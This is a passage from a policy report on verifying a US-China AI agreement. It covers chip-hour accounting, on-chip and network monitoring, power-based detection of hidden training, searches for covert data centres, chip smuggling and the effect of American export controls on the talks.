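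Much of the checking would involve accounting for chip-hours. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million of them. If the inspector can account for 95%, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, training DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours would be enough to train three such models. Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much compute, so training it would take at least two and a half years of unexplained hours at the same monthly rate. A check with a 5% margin could therefore reveal a frontier training run, but could miss a smaller one that still produced a dangerous model.

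A full declaration would include the model's weights, its training data and the company's code, so inspectors need ways to check it without learning those secrets. Baker and colleagues' six layers differ in whom each side has to trust and in what could leak:

| Layer | Who has to trust what | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The inspector trusts the chip's maker, and trusts that the operator has not tampered with it. | Weights, data and code, if the feature has a flaw | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably break them. |
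| Network recorders | Both sides trust the recorder. | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment. |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Both sides trust the sensors and the computers that do the reruns. | Patterns of activity, and whatever the company submits for a rerun | Companies could add sensors to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems. |
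| Whistleblower programmes | The inspector relies on employees to speak up. | Whatever employees reveal | Usable soonest, with unclear reliability |
| Staff interviews | The inspector relies on noticing lies. | Answers that stray beyond the agreed subject | Usable soonest, with unclear reliability |
| National intelligence | Each government relies on its own sources. | Whatever its spies find | Already in use, but hard to prove to others |

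Each layer could in principle detect violations on its own, and a cheating government would have to get past all of them. If three layers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 87.5% of violations, almost the 88% that Coe and Vaynman's formula required in the harder of the two arms control examples. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, since a government that can keep its engineers silent can probably also get them to help fool the sensors.

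### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more physical access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). For example, timing signals between a future chip and servers around the world might show where the chip is. Until someone builds a chip that can do this and resists tampering, inspectors can count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure none leave.

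Inspectors could also check a physical limit on what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry written answers to customers, but not the much larger updates that groups would have to exchange to train one model together. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining and monitoring the equipment, without reading any code. The arrangement would not prevent smaller projects, because in about a year 128 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do as much computing as was used to train DeepSeek-R1.

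The visiting side has to trust its own cameras and the seals on them. The host has to trust that visitors will not steal or sabotage anything. Nuclear inspections address this problem partly by having host officials accompany inspectors at all times. Even with escorts, the visitors would learn the number and type of chips and how the company arranges them.

Three of the six layers rely on people. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. The two governments could encourage reports with rewards and anonymous channels. They could also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to identify who had talked. But a government could limit a secret project to a few carefully vetted people, and may need fewer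 of them as AI does more of the engineering. Employees also may not be able to speak freely to foreign inspectors, particularly in China.

### Security features on the chip

Some chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that they run only approved system software. An agreement could require that software to keep a signed record of all the work the chip does. Another feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let two parties run a computation together without seeing each other's data. An inspector could use it to test a secret model without showing the company the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

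These features could give the most precise evidence, because a record made on the chip shows the actual code and data, which an inspector could only infer from outside. But a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust records made by Nvidia's chips, and an American inspector in China would have the same problem with Huawei's. Even an honest manufacturer makes mistakes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Companies can't repair most flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

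*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposals and finds that the features a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. For instance, a meter built into the chip to count its operations might take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Ansari recommends chips that show when someone has broken into them, a lower standard than chips nobody can break into. That is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can visit and look for signs of a break-in, so the chips would supplement physical access rather than replace it.

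### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could attach a separate device to the cables between chips, record a sample of the traffic, and compare it with the declared work. They could add these recorders to existing data centres, but capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits next to the chips or shares a package with them. The recordings would also contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

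In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording only the data that enter and leave the building. Their device converts each piece of data into a hash, a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The inspector keeps the hashes and the company keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

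Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The cable that carries hashes to the inspector passes through a simple optical splitter, so the company can see everything the inspector receives and confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The proposal is still a design, but a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration in a few months. Its main limitation is that it detects hidden results leaving the building but not the hidden work itself. Somebody could carry a secretly trained model out on a disk, so the device would need guards and cameras around it.

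### Rerunning declared work and metering power

An inspector can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. The company supplies the code, the data and the state of the model at the start of a randomly chosen stretch of training, and the inspector reruns that stretch and checks that the result is roughly the same. An exact match is difficult because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines, so the inspector has to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit.

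Inspectors could repeat a company's work in a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side would supply and run the chips, while the company's side would guard the building and control what left it, ideally only a "pass" or "fail". Models and data would have to be brought into the data centre, so a breach could be very damaging, and Scher and Thiergart call shared computing of this kind "a tall order". Chinese inspectors would face an extra difficulty, because an American company's work is easiest to repeat on the same chips, and American export controls may prevent them from buying those chips. The company might then have to convert its code to run on Chinese chips.

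A successful rerun shows that the declared work is genuine, but the chips could have done other work as well. A power meter might reveal this extra work, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well this works on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. They found that a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved, while a hidden operation could use as little as about 0.51. If the declared work used 1.10 picojoules per operation but the inspector had to allow for 2.19, the difference would be enough to power about two hidden operations for each declared one.

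After adding the uncertainty about how much power an idle chip uses, the researchers calculated the most hidden work that a meter might miss. They expressed it as a share of everything the chip could do in the number format of the declared work:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter might miss |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 34% |
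| Also that the hidden work resembles a real AI model, not the cheapest possible arithmetic | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 5.9% |

The first figure is above 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast. It is a theoretical worst case, but in a real test the researchers hid work worth 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might have. The lower figures in the later rows depend on confirming the chip's clock speed, and inspectors do not yet have a deployable way to do that. Without one, a rerun leaves the figure at about 100%. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the cheat's behaviour. Even if all of these assumptions held, the figure would be 5.9%, slightly more than the unexplained share in the DeepSeek-R1 example.

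### Telling training from other work

Other researchers have tried to identify what kind of work chips are doing, rather than how much. When training a large model, chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter outside a data centre. Their method detected at least 96% of the training that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute samples.

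The best disguise in the study escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised training runs. In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. This is promising for a cheap device that would be hard for an operator to tamper with. However, other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and real data centres may be messier than the simulation.

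Three studies used measurements from real chips:

| Study | Source of the readings | Chips tested | Result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors, once a second | Nine Nvidia models | Classified 98.2% of work correctly | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on the power cable, 10 million times a second | One H200 | Classified 97% of work correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with a second rule |
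| Kimpson | A probe on the power cable, about 200,000 times a second | One H200 | Caught all 188 hidden episodes | Not tested |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector that identifies training from readings such as temperature, power and memory use, which reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. It wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. It learned to catch every disguise it had seen, but did worst against new ones designed by someone with a copy of an earlier version. Inspectors would therefore have reason to keep their latest detector secret, although a company might then suspect that it also collected other information. A greater weakness is that the readings come from equipment the operator controls.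 Unless the chip protects them from tampering, the operator could send false ones.

A probe that the inspector owns avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped one to the power cable of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and made 1,610 five-second recordings. They tried four ways to disguise training. The hardest to detect mixed small amounts of training into ordinary inference, but the researchers caught nearly all of it once they added a second rule, based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even one that escaped detection would delay a training run.

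In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip's current looked like the declared work, rather than trying to recognise training. This method needs no examples of cheating, so it could catch disguises nobody had thought of. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, used some of the recordings as a reference for permitted work, and ran the detector as a continuous monitor. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, some as short as five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

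Kimpson's result looks the best of the three, but it came from easier tests. They used one small model, left out the type of disguise that had most often defeated the other detectors, and included no disguises that adapted to the monitor.

The method also depends on an honest reference recording, and the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes it. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden runs entirely, and it raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector. Testing the monitor with some known training would not have revealed the problem, because it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings closely, and test the monitor with training that was almost as hard to detect as a real cheat's.

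### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours is too many for an inspector watching a whole data centre. In a day, 100,000 chips run for 2.4 million chip-hours, which would produce about 273,000 false alarms, or about three every second.

This figure only illustrates the problem, because it rests on a single false alarm, which is statistically compatible with anything from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day. That alarm also occurred while the chip was idle. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms during declared inference, but it covered less than half an hour of it, so the rate on busy chips could be much higher. A commercial data centre would run many models for many customers, and the inspector would need reference recordings of every kind of work.

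A second check could make the number of false alarms manageable. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds, the chips sit in servers of eight, and inspectors ignore an alarm unless another chip in the same server raises one at the same time. If false alarms occur independently, the total falls from 273,000 a day to about 600. If inspectors require alarms from three chips in the same server at once, it falls to about one every two days. The rule would miss training on a single chip, but this hardly matters if the cap covers only runs that need thousands of chips.

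In practice, false alarms would not be fully independent, because a software update might change how every chip in the building draws current and set off thousands of alarms at once. Inspectors could then rerun the work that the company had declared for those minutes. Repeating ten minutes of work on eight chips for each of 600 alarms would take 800 chip-hours, which 34 chips could finish in a day. If the rerun did not explain an alarm, inspectors could ask the company about it. Kimpson compares this to how nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

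### What chip monitoring cannot show

A chip's power use is weak evidence of what its work is for. Kimpson's monitor responded the same way to real training and to a run that discarded every update and so taught the model nothing. It also could not distinguish training a model to design vaccines from training one to attack power grids.

To learn that, inspectors would have to examine the data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatic filters that would scan users' requests and a model's answers for forbidden research. Many companies already run similar filters, so adding a new category would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the filters covered everything. The inspectors could also review training data, but the two governments would first have to define which data to forbid.

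Chip monitoring also can't show whether a model has adequate safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Training a model to refuse such requests changes the values of its weights but not their number, so a model that refuses and one that helps could use the same energy per word. Checking the safeguards requires testing the model's answers. The methods in this section could support such a test by confirming that the company is running the tested model for its customers. They could not make up for a poor test, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

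## Could hidden computing be found?

The United States and China could probably find a hidden data centre with 100,000 AI chips, but would struggle to find one with 1,000. How much this matters depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, and that number is falling.

### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must supervise any collection of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement. This gives inspectors three tasks: make sure supervised chips are used within the rules, track every new chip from the factory to a supervised data centre, and find chips that are already hidden.

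Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail as dangerous work comes to need less computing. If inspectors have doubts about a supervised data centre, the operator can cut its power. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at a handful of factories. Neither remedy depends much on how many chips a violation takes. But a smaller hidden site is harder to find, because it looks more like an ordinary building and there are more such buildings to check. The eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed nonetheless concentrate on supervising known chips.

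The analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out how the two governments would check each other's enforcement. That is a large omission here, because only China could cut the power to a Chinese data centre.

### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at the few sites involved could register each chip and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would only have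 to search for chips made before the agreement.

China's own chip industry is the main gap in this plan. Huawei is likely to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the American total of about 6.9 million, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited by Feith. A B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, is more than twice as fast as an H100, so even the lower figure would fill 12 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to track these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but Beijing would probably reject that while it is trying to depend less on American chips.

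Imported chips at least come with a sales record. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that new American rules could allow China to buy up to a million Nvidia H200s, which would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could make this year. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of its supply. Ansari warns that once the monitoring hardware a treaty needs has been developed, chip production may not stay concentrated for much longer.

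### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how chips can escape a system that controls sales but does not check where the chips end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the two calculations share some cases. The first also depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion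 and corporate fraud.

Trade records also suggest extensive smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A physical count can reveal a similar gap. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the rest are.

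Investigators usually learn of smuggling too late to stop it. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California server company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that in cases like this, investigators reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then, the buyer could have finished training a model.

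Chips that report their own location could give an earlier warning. Nvidia had built software for this by December 2025, and a US House committee passed a chip security bill in March 2026, according to sources listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Neither would help with the chips already in China.

The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, since it is legal to sell them inside China. Beijing could declare them when it joined an agreement, but American inspectors could not tell whether the declaration was complete. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 data centres of 10,000 each.

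### What a search can find

The best public search so far, by Epoch AI, used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres that house 15% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and their owners were not hiding them, so 15% is a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could find.

Epoch AI traced many more chips to an owner than to a building. It matched 15.7 million, or 78%, to particular companies, mostly from sales figures and company accounts. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

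That limit is loose. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) corrected a bookkeeping error of about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole unexplained remainder. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show what happened to them after delivery. And the total is out of date, because the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

Satellites can help because large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. The difference disappears as sites get smaller:

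| Size in H100-equivalents | Power for the chips and servers | Appearance from outside | Data centres of at least this power worldwide (2023 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building this small | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between the figures above and below |
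| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts. Their figure comes from one open-source study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites. But the study did not include data centres whose owners were trying to hide them. With concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undiscovered site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

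If the local utility shared its electricity records, they could reveal some computing sites that look ordinary from above. But factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock, and a government could build its own power supply.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a country would be more likely to hide a data center in a disguised factory or underground than on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a country could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling would be easy, but repairs would be hard. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and engineers often have to fix such faults by hand. The builders would also need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide that can lay the necessary power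 cables, and other governments can track those ships. Teague and colleagues find that an underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction, so governments would need to start watching before an agreement took effect.

### How long would a hidden cluster need?

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If 10,000 H100s averaged 40% of their peak speed, they would together perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days, and one of 10²⁵ would take about 29 days.

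The table shows the same calculation for several legal thresholds and well-known models. The training figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 29 days |
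| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 days | 3 months |
| European Union threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 10 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months | 5 years |
| California threshold for safety duties | 10²⁶ | 10 months | 8 years |

An agreement that banned secret runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore be fairly easy to enforce. Anyone breaking it would have to either build a site that satellites would probably notice or use a smaller one and wait most of a year or longer for the run to finish. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, because a site near the limit of detection could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month and one of 10²⁴ within three days.

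A longer training run is more likely to be exposed because each month gives someone another chance to talk or make a mistake. If other methods had a 10% chance of exposing the site each month, they would catch a 290-day run 64% of the time and a 29-day run only about 10% of the time. The 10% figure is invented, and a site could also be exposed during construction. A very large secret project might still escape detection, since a concealed site with 100,000 H100s would finish even a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days.

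A high limit on training is therefore easier to enforce, but it also permits more powerful models, including any that turn out to be dangerous. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four specify a limit above which training would be banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A 10,000-chip site would take eight years to reach the highest limit.

### Why a threshold loses its value

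*The Closing Window* argues that a training threshold works only if developers need large, monitored clusters to exceed it and any model they can train below it is safe. Better training methods undermine the second condition because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The 10,000-chip site could then train it in 32 days instead of 290.

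Governments also face pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so the European threshold covers more models over time, and some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶. That would make sense if the aim was to regulate only the leading companies. But an agreement against a particular danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, would have to lower its threshold as models needed less compute to provide that help.

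Biological models may need a much lower threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A hundred H100 chips could reach 10²³ operations in 29 days, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small.

Distributed training makes hidden computing harder to find. Rahman concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed today's legal thresholds by spreading a run across many small sites, though at a higher cost. He recommends tracking chips, tracing payments, protecting whistleblowers and requiring owners to register smaller clusters. These measures would help, but the registration requirement would bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under an agreement meant for a few AI companies.

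A training threshold also doesn't cover what happens after training. Many models give better answers when they use more compute on a problem, and an owner can run many copies at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small sites running finished models, each too small to detect, might together match a frontier deployment. A cheat could also start from an open-weight model, since further training usually takes far less compute than the original run. Scher and colleagues' proposal would ban further training above 10²³ operations, but 1,000 H100s could do that much in three days.

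Tracking new chips would still limit how far a secret project could go. If a country had hidden a million of the world's 20.2 million chips, it would have 5% of the total. If the supervised stock then doubled every nine months and the country hid no new chips, the hidden share would fall to about 0.3% in three years. The secret project would probably fall well behind the leading developers, which would reassure a government worried about losing a race. But the hidden chips could still train a model that helped to make a pathogen, so a government worried about that would not be reassured.

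The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a discussion of its post *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips out of 20.2 million. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's plan competently, and the group says it remains very uncertain about covert projects.

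### Informants and spies

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. People can reveal a building's purpose, which often isn't visible in a photograph of its roof. Public documents can sometimes help too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used thousands of Chinese military procurement notices to show that the armed forces were buying advanced American chips. However, a government breaking an agreement would be unlikely to publicize its purchases.

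Spies may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that they will, because AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also fill it with disinformation. A government still has to recruit spies, and it may be unable to show their evidence to others without exposing them.

Whistleblowers could speak more openly, but they have far more opportunity to do so in the United States than in China. An American engineer who discovers a secret training run can approach Congress, a court or a newspaper. California's AI law also protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. China encourages some reporting too, and pays for tips about suspected spies. But its courts and press answer to the Communist Party, and officials have punished people for unwelcome warnings. In January 2020, police reprimanded the doctor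 Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19.

This gives China an advantage in verification, because an American violation is more likely to become public than a Chinese one. The advantage would be smaller if the government itself committed the violation. An American who told Beijing about a classified project could go to prison for life. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security.

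An agreement would therefore have to make it legal in both countries to report violations to its inspectors, and offer informants and their families somewhere safe to live. Even then, perhaps few people in China would trust the promise. Informants are also least likely at small sites, which have fewer staff and are the hardest to find by satellite.

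## How do chip controls and commercial rivalry affect the talks?

In 2026 the United States tightened its controls on AI chips while it opened talks with China on AI risk, and China kept talking. The controls have not stopped the two governments from exchanging views or agreeing to warn each other of accidents. But the controls probably make it harder to agree on limits for open-weight models, because a Chinese company that is short of chips can most easily reach foreign customers by letting them run its models on their own computers.

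### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose of these controls as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. Washington therefore can't easily tell Beijing that the controls are only a military precaution.

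The controls have become broader over time, but with several reversals:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of the fastest AI chips and chip-making machines to China. |
| October 2023 | It adds slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first rules. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule. |
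| April 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and allows them again three months later. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

Before November, Chinese companies often used data centres outside China to rent chips that Washington would not let them buy. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of its own measure of chip performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about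 five months to train DeepSeek-R1 and more than 40 years to train Grok 4.

Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run or adjust a model, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model. They might rent just under the limit in several places, although BIS counts data centres that work together as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

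### Who is refusing the H200?

The H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that, by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached mainland China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

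Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or one of the numbers is wrong.

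Bessent attributed the weak trade to "a paucity of orders" from China as it builds its own chips, AsiaOne reports. The reluctance to buy seems to come more from the Chinese government than from Chinese companies. Demand for AI computing is growing in China, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s when Beijing let them. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology and distrusts the chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. A chip that reported its location to foreign inspectors would probably raise the same suspicion.

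### Do the controls give Washington leverage?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety work and give China a reason to bargain. McGuire's plan to widen the lead before negotiating limits rests on this argument. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

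It is unclear whether a shortage of American chips influenced China's decision to agree to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. China agreed to both during the shortage, but Chinese experts had called for talks months earlier, and both arrangements serve China's interests too.

Washington has hardly tried to trade access to chips for safety commitments. When it relaxed export rules for the H200 chip, it imposed security conditions on buyers and a 25% tariff, which it collects by routing the chips through the United States on their way to China. It did not publicly ask Beijing to test models or restrict their release. The decision to relax the rules followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS later pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports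 to China*).

Even if Washington tried to bargain with the H200, it would have little leverage, since Beijing has refused most of the H200s it could have had. Remote access to newer chips might give Washington more leverage, because it let Chinese companies use those chips without importing them, and Beijing did not have to rely on American hardware inside China.

### Do they make safety look like a pretext?

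Some people in Beijing suspect that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. The chip controls make this suspicion reasonable because they slow even Chinese work on medicine and weather forecasting. If Americans mainly feared accidents and terrorism, they could concentrate on dangerous models instead. A Chinese official might therefore see a request to restrict open-weight models as another attempt to weaken Chinese companies.

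A test of how much this matters came in November, when BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi. China could have suspended talks with the United States, as it did over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. Instead, Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, and asked for closer coordination on AI risks.

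But Beijing had other reasons to stay calm. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two governments had not finished a round of tariff cuts. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip rules to test the relationship. It is unknown whether the AI session promised for November took place. If China quietly postponed it because of the rule, the damage would be greater than the scenes in Shenzhen suggest.

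Suspicion is also less of an obstacle to talks than to limits on AI models. China can compare testing methods with a government it distrusts and lose very little, but if it restricted its companies' models and the American concern about safety turned out to be a pretext, those companies would have lost customers for nothing.

### Can controls and talks run separately?

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI dialogue altogether. The Cold War offers some support for this, since the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the years when Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

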